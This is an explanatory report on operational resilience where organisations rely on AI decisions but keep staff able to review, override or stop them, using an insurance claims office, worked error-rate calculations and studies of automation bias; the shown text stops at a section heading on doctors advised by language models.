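# Operational resilience in organisations that rely on AI decisions and can override them

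## What it means to rely on AI decisions and still be able to override them

Insurers, banks, employers and public bodies now let AI systems make decisions that their staff used to make, such as whether to pay a claim, what price to quote, how risky a borrower is, and whether a software change may go live. Many of these organisations keep qualified people who can investigate and reverse these decisions. Operational resilience, a term that financial regulators have defined, here concerns whether that power keeps an organisation working correctly when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

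### Important services and how much disruption they can bear

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its expectations in *SS1/21 Operational resilience* in March 2021. It defines operational resilience as the ability of firms and the financial sector to prevent, adapt to, respond to, recover from and learn from disruptions. The Basel Committee, which writes standards for bank supervisors around the world, defines it more briefly in *Operational resilience* (2026) as a bank's ability "to deliver critical operations through disruption". Both bodies assume that disruptions will happen and focus on what the firm does when they do.

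For any organisation, operational resilience is the ability to keep delivering important services correctly and within tolerable limits during a disruption, and to recover afterwards. The word "correctly" is in neither official definition, but it matters a good deal once an AI makes the decisions.

An important service is one that outsiders depend on and whose disruption would do serious harm. For insurers, the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), a joint paper by the UK's financial regulators, counts harm to the protection of policyholders, so paying claims is an obvious candidate. Payroll is not, since it serves the firm itself. The AI is part of how an important service is delivered, not an important service itself. In a similar example from the PRA, a firm cannot trade if the risk clearance process its trades need is down, so that process has to be resilient as well.

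An impact tolerance is the most disruption to a service that the organisation has decided it can accept, usually stated as a length of time. The PRA's examples are 24 hours, or the end of the day. A time limit suits an outage but works poorly for an AI that issues wrong decisions, because the service never stops. An insurer's claimants would still get their answers within minutes, so the insurer would never breach the limit. To cover wrong decisions, it needs a second measure, such as the number of people wrongly refused before somebody steps in. In its rules, the PRA tells firms to consider other measures alongside time. It also accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot vouch for its data.

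### A wrong AI and an absent AI

An AI decision is an output of an AI system that takes effect, or will take effect unless a person intervenes. A service that depends on such decisions can go wrong if the AI keeps running but decides wrongly, or if the AI is unavailable.

An outage is easy to notice, but wrong decisions often are not, because AI outputs can be useful, confident and wrong at the same time, as the CSFI's *It's Still Not Magic* (2026), a think-tank report on AI in finance, points out. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record a similar contrast for the financial system as a whole. Members of the consortium, a forum in which banks, insurers and technology firms talk to UK regulators, said that the effects of a provider outage could spread within minutes, while correlated errors build up gradually and may become apparent only when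 someone compares one firm with another.

Wrong decisions and outages also need different remedies. People can review and override a wrong decision, but an outage leaves no decision to examine or replace, so the organisation needs another way of doing the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between error detection, where people spot bad output and decide whether to override it, and handover, where people take over because the AI has failed or reached the limit of its competence. Being good at one does not guarantee that an organisation is good at the other.

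### The claims office

An insurance office might use AI to decide 10,000 household claims a month, which is roughly 480 each working day, or 60 an hour. The AI reads the claim form, the photographs and the policy, then pays or refuses the claim, and the claimant gets an email within minutes. Experienced claims handlers work in the same building.

An AI refuses an insurance claim for a fallen kitchen ceiling because the policy excludes floods. A claims handler opens the file and finds a plumber's invoice for a burst pipe, which the policy covers. She is carrying out a review, in which a qualified person examines an AI decision with access to the underlying facts. When she pays the claim, she makes an override, which replaces a single AI decision with a person's own. This is a corrective override because it replaces a wrong decision with a right one. If the water had come from a flood, paying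 the claim would have been a false override, which replaces a right decision with a wrong one.

Her override changes one claim, but the AI will treat the next burst pipe as it treated this one. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) distinguishes this kind of intervention from an emergency shutdown and from reconfiguring the system, and argues that if people have to intervene routinely, the organisation would do better to reconfigure or replace the AI.

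To prevent the next wrong refusal, someone has to stop the AI, so that it makes no further decisions until someone restores it. (The EU's AI Act also treats overriding an output and stopping the system as distinct abilities, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on oversight law.) Stopping the AI does nothing for claimants it has already refused, and it creates a new problem because the organisation must now manage without the system. At the consortium's February meeting, some members worried that using a kill switch on a faulty system could block payments across the financial system (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

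The office then needs a fallback, a way to get the work done when the AI is stopped or unavailable. Handlers may decide claims by hand, simpler software may pay the small ones, or another model may take over. The Basel Committee suggests that banks consider bringing an outsourced service back in-house. A second model is a weaker fallback if it runs on the same cloud service as the first. Consortium members noted in February that shared dependencies can make systems fail together even when the models differ.

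Sharma and Pursiainen's *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes a human "on the loop", who supervises and may override, from a human "in the loop", who must approve each action before it happens. Strictly speaking, an output that waits for approval is a recommendation and not yet an AI decision. In practice, the approval may be little more than a formality. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a manager who rejects a job applicant with a click, based on a low automated score. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) advises organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. That paper is from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data.

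### What a working override needs

Blind dependence means relying on AI decisions with no working way to notice when they are wrong, reverse them or do without them. An organisation that employs reviewers can still be blindly dependent if they provide only nominal review, meaning that the review exists on paper but the reviewers lack the time, information, skill or authority to change the decision.

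*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In practice, a handler in the claims office needs six things: a sign that something is wrong, independent access to the facts, competence, time, authority to override the AI without being penalised, and a way to reverse what has already taken effect. If the handler with the burst-pipe claim lacks even one of these, she is reviewing it in name only.

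A reviewer never opens a file without a sign that something may be wrong, which might be a complaint, a jump in the refusal rate or a routine sample of decisions. It would be unwise to rely on the AI to flag problems because, as the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns, a system may have no mechanism for passing on cases it cannot handle. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore includes sampling decision logs (it gives 10% as an example) and planting deliberate anomalies to see whether staff notice.

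If she does open it but sees only the AI's summary, "water entered from outside, excluded", she will agree, as most people would. But she will have checked the AI's conclusion only against the AI's own account of the facts. She needs the photographs and the invoice, and preferably a chance to form her own view before she sees the AI's. A fluent explanation can't replace these, and the EDPS notes that a coherent one can lend credibility to a flawed model.

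A trainee who has the whole file may still make the wrong decision because he does not know that the policy covers burst pipes. Staff can also lose their competence in the years after an organisation adopts the AI, which is a reason for the EDPS's suggestion that organisations periodically test how staff decide without the system.

Whether reviewers have enough time is easier to measure. If one handler has to confirm every decision, she has a minute for each, even if she takes no breaks, and looking at the photographs alone may take longer. Poland's public employment service had a similar problem. Between 2014 and 2019, it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the formal right to override the category, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that right.

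Some local managers in Poland discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A handler may then let a refusal stand even when certain that the claim is good. Sterz and colleagues point out that people may also hold back if they have to file a report for every override, and a bonus for speed would probably have a similar effect. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) observe in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* that detecting a problem has limited value when nobody has the authority to pause the system or redirect a case. The EDPS checklist includes a formal power to halt the whole system without risk of reprisal.

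Last, the override has to change what happens to the claimant. If the handler's button changes the record on her screen but the refusal letter still goes out, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. If the letter went out last week, the claimant may have borrowed money for the repair or given up. Reversal then means finding everyone affected by the same fault, reopening their claims and making good the loss where possible. Money paid out in error is even harder to recover. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the ICO's draft guidance would count human involvement as meaningful only if it comes while the decision can still change.

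Even a handler with all six has her own biases. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues think it is especially likely with a reliable system, because people can then reasonably turn their attention elsewhere. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's recommendations even when they are better than one's own judgement. In the claims office, automation bias leaves wrong refusals uncorrected, and algorithm aversion produces false overrides.

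### The same bad day in two offices

Suppose two such offices use the same AI, one blindly dependent on it and the other with a working override. Both have decided that no claimant should wait more than two working days for a decision, and that a single fault should cause no more than 30 wrong refusals.

On a Tuesday in January, after a hard frost, burst pipes make up a fifth of the claims, or 12 an hour. The supplier updated the model overnight, and it now misclassifies burst pipes as floods. (Consortium members complained in February that such changes often come at short notice and that firms have limited control over them.) At 2 pm, for an unrelated reason, the supplier's service goes down until the next morning.

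| Time | Blind dependence | Working override |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 am | The AI wrongly refuses 12 claims. A clerk confirms refusals in batches without opening them. | The AI wrongly refuses the same 12. A monitor shows far more water-damage refusals than on a normal morning. |
| 10–11 am | Wrong refusals reach 24. Callers learn that they can appeal online, where the same AI decides the appeal. | A handler opens six refusals, finds five burst pipes and overrides those five. At 10.30 she stops the AI for water claims. Wrong refusals end at 18. |
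| 11 am–2 pm | Wrong refusals reach 60. The managers' screen shows an average decision time of four minutes. | Handlers decide new water claims by hand. They trace and reverse the other 13 wrong refusals. One handler, by now suspicious of everything, also pays for a real flood. |
| 2–5 pm | The service is down. Another 180 claims arrive and nobody can decide them. | The service is down. Handlers take on the other claims as well, starting with homes that people cannot live in. Simple software pays the smallest. A queue forms. |
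| Next morning | The AI returns with the same fault, works through the 180 waiting claims and wrongly refuses 36 of them. | The AI returns for everything except water claims, which stay with the handlers until the supplier has corrected the update. |

The blindly dependent office was acceptably fast on Tuesday. Sixty people got a wrong answer promptly, and the 180 in the queue waited one night, well within two working days. But by noon the office had exceeded its limit on wrong refusals without knowing it. The other office was slower between 10.30 am and 2 pm because people were deciding the water claims, and it ended the day with one false override.

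The example is an easy case for the handlers because the fault was large, affected one type of claim, and left plumbers' invoices in the files. If the update had spoiled one claim in 500, or about one a day, the monitor would not have detected it and a small sample would probably have missed it. The office also had handlers free to take over, and whether real offices can spare them depends on error rates and staffing. Consortium members doubted in June that a human in the loop is practical in every setting.

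### What the different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence can establish whether real organisations resemble the office with the working override. Calculations can show the error rates and workloads at which review does more good than harm, but they require separate evidence of how good reviewers are. Controlled experiments can provide it, because the experimenter knows the right answers and can plant wrong ones. However, participants usually do a short task with no manager watching their figures. Studies inside working organisations include real managers and stakes, but often have no agreed right answer to compare decisions with.

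Operating records can show how often people step in and whether many cases need them at once. They are poor evidence of quality, because an excellent AI and a reviewer who never opens a file would both tend to produce a very low override rate. Case reports trace a failure step by step and are the best guide to which condition was missing, but investigators write them mostly about disasters, so they don't show how common such failures are. Useful evidence about the fallback comes from studies of skill over time and from drills in which staff do the work unaided. Surveys and audits cover far more organisations than any of these sources, but much of what they record is the organisations' own written accounts of themselves.

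## When review and override reduce errors: a worked calculation

Most months have no fault like the burst-pipe one, but reviewers can make false overrides in any month. The short calculation below shows when review does more good than harm. All the claims office figures in it are invented for illustration.

### The error rate after review

Call the AI's error rate e. Let h be the chance that a reviewer overrides a wrong decision, and f the chance that she overrides a right one. Every decision here is a yes or a no, so overriding a wrong one always makes it right. After review, the remaining errors are the wrong decisions that she let stand, e(1 − h), and the right decisions that she reversed, (1 − e)f. The error rate is therefore

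e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate is e. Review lowers it only if e·h, the share of decisions correctly overridden, is greater than (1 − e)·f, the share wrongly overridden.

Suppose the handlers review all 10,000 claims in a month. They override 60% of the wrong decisions (h = 0.6) and 2% of the right ones (f = 0.02).

| AI error rate | Wrong before review | Corrective overrides | False overrides | Wrong after review |
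|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 198 | 238 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 2,400 | 120 | 1,720 |

When the AI's error rate is 5%, review removes 110 errors. When the rate is 1%, review adds 138. At that rate the AI makes 99 right decisions for every wrong one, so handlers who wrongly override 2% of the right decisions make more than three false overrides for each correction. The break-even error rate is f/(h + f), where f is the share of right decisions that handlers override and h is the share of wrong decisions they correct. Here it is 3.2%. If the supplier reduces the AI's error rate from 5% to 1%, review will start to add errors even though the handlers work exactly as before.

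Better reviewers would lower the break-even point, but h and f tend to rise together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat spotting inaccurate or unfair outputs as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory describes how people decide from noisy evidence whether something is there, and in its terms h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A handler who becomes more suspicious catches more wrong refusals but also reverses more right ones. Raising h without raising f takes more skill or better evidence.

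Managers cannot work out h and f from the number of overrides. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their decisions are 100% accurate if every override corrects a wrong recommendation, but only 33.3% accurate if every override rejects a right one. In the claims office's 1% month, the handlers' 258 overrides could leave anywhere from 158 to 358 errors.

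Planted errors, which the EDPS checklist already includes, would give an estimate of h. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrides a machine with known errors is not reviewing it. To estimate f, a second handler would have to recheck a sample of the overrides.

### Override as insurance

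Review leaves the office with 138 more errors in a month at 1% and 2,280 fewer in a month at 40%. It therefore works like insurance, with small regular losses and occasional large gains. If a share q of months is faulty, review breaks even when 2,280q = 138(1 − q), which gives q = 5.7%, or about two months in every three years.

This calculation assumes that handlers perform as well in a faulty month as in any other. If h drops to 0.2 when the fault arrives, the policy's benefit in a faulty month shrinks to 680 fewer errors, and the policy breaks even only if about 17% of months, or one in six, are faulty.

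Such a drop can occur even if reviewers are not lazy. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a reviewer who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own. She gets a reward for being right and a penalty for being wrong, with a deduction for effort if she works out her own answer. She does best by accepting whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least as high as her own, or lower by no more than the effort deduction divided by the sum of the reward and penalty. If the reward and penalty are both 1 and the effort deduction is 0.2, a handler who would be right 95% of the time accepts the AI's answers if she believes it is right at least 85% of the time. After two years of a 1% monthly error rate, she will believe it is right 99% of the time, and will continue to believe so for a while after its actual accuracy has fallen to 60%.

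The office can partly choose the size of the premium. A common assumption in signal detection theory is that the evidence of error follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right decisions and one for wrong ones. If so, the same handler could move to any of the settings below just by becoming more or less willing to override.

| Handler's readiness to override | h | f | Errors in a 1% month | Errors in a 40% month |
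|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Reluctant | 0.39 | 0.005 | about 110 | 2,470 |
| As before | 0.60 | 0.02 | 238 | 1,720 |
| Suspicious | 0.75 | 0.05 | 520 | 1,300 |

Where a 1% error rate is normal, reluctant handlers are the better choice. They add only about 10 errors in an ordinary month, so they prevent as many errors as they add if 0.7% of months are faulty. The original setting leads to fewer errors than they do only if more than about one month in seven is faulty.

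The calculation so far assumes that the fault runs for the whole month, but an attentive office would stop it sooner. When the error rate goes from 1% to 40%, overrides jump from 2.6% of claims to 25%, and someone should notice and stop the AI. The office could see the jump by reviewing a random 5% of claims, or 24 a day. This would take 50 hours a month instead of 1,000 and add about seven errors in an ordinary month. In a faulty month, overrides in the sample would rise from fewer than one a day to about six. Sampling therefore gives much of the protection of full review with far less reviewing, provided that the office has a fallback once it has stopped the AI. If the error rate rose from 1% to only 3%, though, overrides in the sample would rise from about 0.6 a day to 0.9, and it could take weeks to tell that from chance.

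### Formal results on human adjustment

Economists and operations researchers have reached similar conclusions in more general settings. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) studies a manager who caps an algorithm's output. For example, if the software recommends $5.10 for a gallon of petrol, the manager might cap the price at $5.00 because a nearby station charges $4.80. The paper shows that the cap usually brings no benefit if the algorithm keeps getting closer to the best decision as data accumulate and the manager's rule does not.

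They also identify conditions in which the cap can help even when data are plentiful. The algorithm may lack a relevant fact, such as a rival's prices. It may assume the wrong kind of relationship between price and demand, or somebody may have fed it corrupted data. These conditions resemble the claims office's faulty months. The manager's crude rule is useful then because it does not depend on whatever caused the algorithm's error.

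In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) split the value of a recommendation system into two parts. The first is the result if people followed every recommendation and decided unaided where there was none. The second is the gain or loss from everything they do differently. In the claims office, the second part is a loss of 138 correct decisions in an ordinary month and a gain of 2,280 in a faulty one. An organisation can estimate the first part from past cases if its records are good enough. The second is harder to estimate because people may respond differently to each new version of the system, so an organisation cannot tell from an accuracy test of the AI alone whether overriding it will reduce errors.

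The error formula also treats each claim as separate, but some decisions come in sequence. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models a person who follows the algorithm at some steps and their old practice at others. It proves that even rare departures from the algorithm can make the result arbitrarily worse than either the algorithm or the old practice alone, but also gives examples in which the mixture beats both. For instance, a claims AI might approve cheap drying of a wet wall on the condition that an inspector checks it in a week, whereas the old practice was to replace the wall at once and skip the inspection. Either plan could work alone, but if a handler accepts the drying and then cancels the inspection out of habit, the wall may stay damp and grow mould.

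### When one error costs more than the other

A count of errors gives them all equal weight, although a wrong refusal can leave a household with a hole in the ceiling, while a wrong payment may cost the insurer a few hundred pounds. Suppose the handlers review only refusals, with the same rates as before. Each corrective override now prevents a wrong refusal, and each false override causes a wrong payment. At a 1% error rate there are 3.3 false overrides for each corrective one, so in an ordinary month review reduces total harm if a wrong refusal does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a wrong payment. An insurer that considers a wrong refusal ten times as harmful should want this review every month, even without counting the protection it gives when the AI makes more errors than usual.

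The same reasoning applies to a single claim. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) considers someone choosing between a safe action and a risky one. She should take the risk if the probability of a bad outcome is at most a/(a + b), where a is the cost of playing safe needlessly and b is the cost of taking the risk and being wrong. If wrongly refusing a claim (playing safe) costs 4 and wrongly paying it (taking the risk) costs 1, the handler should pay unless she is more than 80% sure that the policy does not cover the claim.

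McLaughlin and Spiess then add a personal penalty, such as an audit or a reprimand, for making a mistake against the machine's advice. If wrongly paying a claim that the AI refused carries a penalty of 3 for the handler, her threshold falls from 80% to 4/(4 + 1 + 3), or 50%. She will let the refusal stand on every claim she thinks is between 50% and 80% likely to be invalid, although by the insurer's own reckoning she should pay. They suggest that the algorithm give no recommendation when it is unsure, so that the handler has no advice to contradict.

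Withholding advice can change the mix of errors as well as the total. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a test with clinicians in which the system could withhold 28 of 135 predictions, chosen because the model was right on them only about 10% of the time. Withholding them reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives (missed conditions). This does more harm than good if missing pneumonia is much worse than wrongly suspecting it.

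### When reviewer and AI share a blind spot

Because h is an average, it does not show which errors the reviewers catch. If the AI and the handlers work from the same outdated policy wording, they will refuse the same valid claims. Suppose handlers catch none of the errors caused by the old wording and 60% of all others. If the old wording causes two thirds of the errors in a faulty month, h falls to 0.2, the value at which the break-even point rose to 17%. Hiring more handlers would not raise h if they worked from the same document.

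Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a more general result. They assume that the person and the algorithm are both calibrated, meaning that when either gives claims a 70% chance of being valid, 70% of those claims are valid. Any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or a no will then, in some settings, do worse than the less accurate of the two parties, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same one. Such rules include averaging the probabilities and following whoever is more confident.

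A handler's confidence may be reliable across all claims but unreliable for those on which the AI disagrees with her. Suppose she considers each of 1,000 claims 95% likely to be valid, and 950 are. The AI approves 940, all valid, and refuses the other 60, of which 10 are valid and 50 are not. If she relies on her 95% estimate and overrides all 60 refusals, she corrects 10 errors and introduces 50.

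The theorem's one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated party that is certain. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party decide by default and the other override only obvious mistakes, such as refusing a claim as flood damage when the file contains a plumber's invoice for a burst pipe. The reluctant handlers work in much this way. To go further, an organisation needs either independent judgements or records of how both parties did on the same cases. The claims office could build such records by establishing the right answer in a sample of past disagreements.

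### Enough people to review, too few to take over

Reviewing 10,000 claims a month at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or about seven people working 140 hours each. Deciding a claim from scratch takes longer, say 30 minutes, because someone has to read the whole file and write to the claimant. Deciding all 10,000 without the AI would therefore take 5,000 hours, or about 36 people. In an outage, the seven reviewers could decide only about a fifth of the claims, even if they did nothing else.

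In a working day 480 claims arrive and the seven can decide about 94, so the queue grows by 386 a day.

| Working day of the outage | Claims waiting at close | Time to clear them by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 386 | 4 working days |
| 2 | 772 | 8 working days |
| 3 | 1,158 | 12 working days |
| 5 | 1,930 | 21 working days |
| 10 | 3,860 | 41 working days |

The office had promised a decision within two working days. If the handlers take claims in order of arrival, by the end of the third day they will have decided 282 of the first day's 480 claims, and the other 198 will be late. To keep the queue from growing, simple software or another fallback would have to take four fifths of the work, which is more than a few people borrowed from another department could handle.

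Partial stops are more manageable. If the office stops the AI for a fifth of its claims, 96 a day go to the handlers, almost exactly what seven people can decide. But that leaves nobody to review the AI's decisions on the other 384. Recovery is also slow. The AI can decide a five-day backlog of 1,930 claims quickly, but reviewing those decisions takes another 193 hours, about four days' work for a team that the normal flow already keeps fully busy. Reviewers would be strongly tempted to approve the decisions without checking them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes watching the length of the queue and comparing the median review time with the time available, since either can show that reviewers no longer have enough time.

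### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Reviewing everything is expensive, so an organisation might send people only the cases on which the AI is least sure. *READY or Not* (2026), which applies this idea to AI agents in companies, traces it to the reject rule that Chow worked out for character recognition in the 1950s. Learning to defer, a more recent approach, also considers how likely the person is to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the basic version, in which the system passes a case on if the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI's own best answer is.

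Suppose the claims office reviews only the 10% of claims on which the AI is least certain, and in an ordinary month those 1,000 claims contain 60 of the AI's 100 errors. Their error rate is 6%, above the 3.2% break-even point, so review now helps. In a faulty month, the AI misreads burst pipes as floods with full confidence, and the claims under review contain only 10% of the errors.

| | Review everything | Review the least certain 10% |
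|---|---|---|
| Errors in a 1% month | 238 | 83 |
| Errors in a 40% month | 1,720 | 3,772 |
| Review hours a month | 1,000 | 100 |
| Claims the reviewers could decide in a month without the AI | about 2,000 | 200 |

Selective review works better in ordinary months and costs much less, but it gives up most of the protection against AI failures and nearly all of the staff who could take over from the AI. Adding a random sample of the confident decisions would restore the organisation's ability to detect such failures, but it would not restore the staff.

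*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a model that got 7.31% of 1,218 test prompts wrong. The 80% of answers in which the model was most confident contained 25 errors, a rate of 2.56%. If an organisation accepted those answers unchecked and reviewed only the remaining fifth, its reviewers would miss more than a quarter of the model's errors.

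A confidence cut-off that works on one kind of case may fail on another. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) looked at answers that a model gave with at least 90% confidence. The model was wrong in 3.9% of these answers on a set of biology questions and 38.1% on questions about scientific papers, although the second figure rests on only 21 answers. An insurer that sets its cut-off using summer claims should check it again in winter, when the kinds of claims may differ.

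Reviewers must also correct the errors they find. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), on software that judges the tone of news and other texts, calculates how much accuracy would improve if every error in the least confident 10% of answers were corrected and no right answer were made wrong, and calls that bound unattainable. Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence. When the model was wrong, 61% still adopted its suggestion, and those who rejected it were right only 28.9% of the time. Rejecting a wrong answer is enough for a yes-or-no claim, but when there are several possible answers, the reviewer must still find the right one.

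How many reviewers an organisation needs depends on how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison from the *READY or Not* work in which two systems differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. With 10,000 claims a month and six minutes per review, the difference would be 96 hours of work a month.

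A fixed cut-off also does not adjust when the number of uncertain cases rises or falls. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem on social platforms such as Facebook, which reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in spring 2023. When borderline posts surge, a fixed cut-off sends reviewers more than they can handle, and in quiet periods it leaves them idle while the AI makes mistakes they could have caught. Lykouris and Weng instead send a post to review only if the expected harm from leaving it to the AI exceeds the harm from the extra delay, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. They also show that a type of post that is usually harmless but varies a great deal may deserve more review than a borderline type that varies little. They assume that reviewers are always right, so their model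 cannot show what happens when f is above zero.

Reviewers who can manage only a limited number of overrides also have to decide when to use them. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out the best policy for a reviewer with a fixed number of overrides and cases left. She should override only if the gain now is at least as large as the expected value of keeping the override for later. For example, if she has one override left for two claims, half of all claims offer a gain, and the average gain among those is £400, then keeping the override for the second claim has an expected value of £200. She should therefore use it on the first claim only for a gain of £200 or more.

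The policy depends on the relative sizes of the gains, so doubling every amount doesn't change it. If most gains are modest and a few are enormous, she should save her overrides for the enormous ones, but if the gains are all similar, she can use her overrides early. Claims after a storm probably fit the first case, since a few households will have lost their homes.

### Reviewers who tire

These calculations assume that h and f stay constant through the day. If h falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and f rises from 0.02 to 0.04 over an afternoon's work, the break-even error rate rises from 3.2% to 9.1%. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time would then leave 680 errors after review, compared with 500 without it.

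People's performance does change this much. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. They also found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points in the second half of their session.

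*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) builds such changes into the deferral rule. Its simulated reviewer improves over the first few cases, peaks, then declines along an S-shaped curve to a floor. Only the cases she handles add to her fatigue, so after the peak each case sent to her makes her slightly worse at the next. The system learns which cases are worth sending to her despite the added fatigue, while keeping her workload between a lower and an upper limit.

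Researchers used a standard set of images in 100 categories to test a method that allows for reviewer fatigue. They averaged accuracy over every way of dividing the work between person and AI. With a reviewer who tired quickly, their method scored 72.4% and the best older method 67.4%. With one who hardly tired, the scores were 79.6% and 78.8%, so most of the benefit came from allowing for fatigue. Their method also did best with a published fatigue curve, in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. All these tests used a simulated reviewer, who tired equally with every case and recovered only between sessions.

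The system built by Mou and colleagues learns from a reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers, rather than assuming a particular fatigue curve. When they replayed real answers from three image labellers, accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than under a rule that ignored time, although with 200 answers from each person the smallest gain could have been chance. The system has a reviewer's answers only for the cases it sent her, so if it rarely sends her any, it may not detect that she has recovered.

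Mou and colleagues acknowledge a more serious danger for resilience. As the reviewer tires, the AI takes over more cases, which reduces oversight if the AI itself is at fault. On the frosty Tuesday, a surge of burst-pipe claims would have worn out the handlers by lunchtime. A deferral rule that relied on the AI's confidence would then have sent the next burst-pipe claims back to the model that was misreading them. Mou and colleagues advise letting people override the AI even on cases the system has taken away from them.

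## Experiments: do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

The worked calculation assumed that handlers override 60% of the AI's wrong decisions, a figure that experiments can test.

### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the supposed AI seem reliable. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

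| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but still less than half the time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages to hospitals, partly because the AI was simulated. The experiment also didn't test the radiologists without AI suggestions, so they may have made some of the errors anyway.

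In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the marking. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. These numbers are small, but because the scans were the same, the difference must come from the AI's advice or from chance.

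### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

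A lot depended on which was better. Where people beat the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI beat people, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both of these:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
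| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People's overrides met the break-even condition in the bird task but not in the hotel-review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI on it.

The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

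A negative average is not enough to decide whether an organisation should keep its reviewers. In a month when the AI is faulty, the claims handlers' situation is like the bird case rather than the hotel-review case. They can make use of this only if they notice that the AI's advice has got worse.

### Doctors advised by language models

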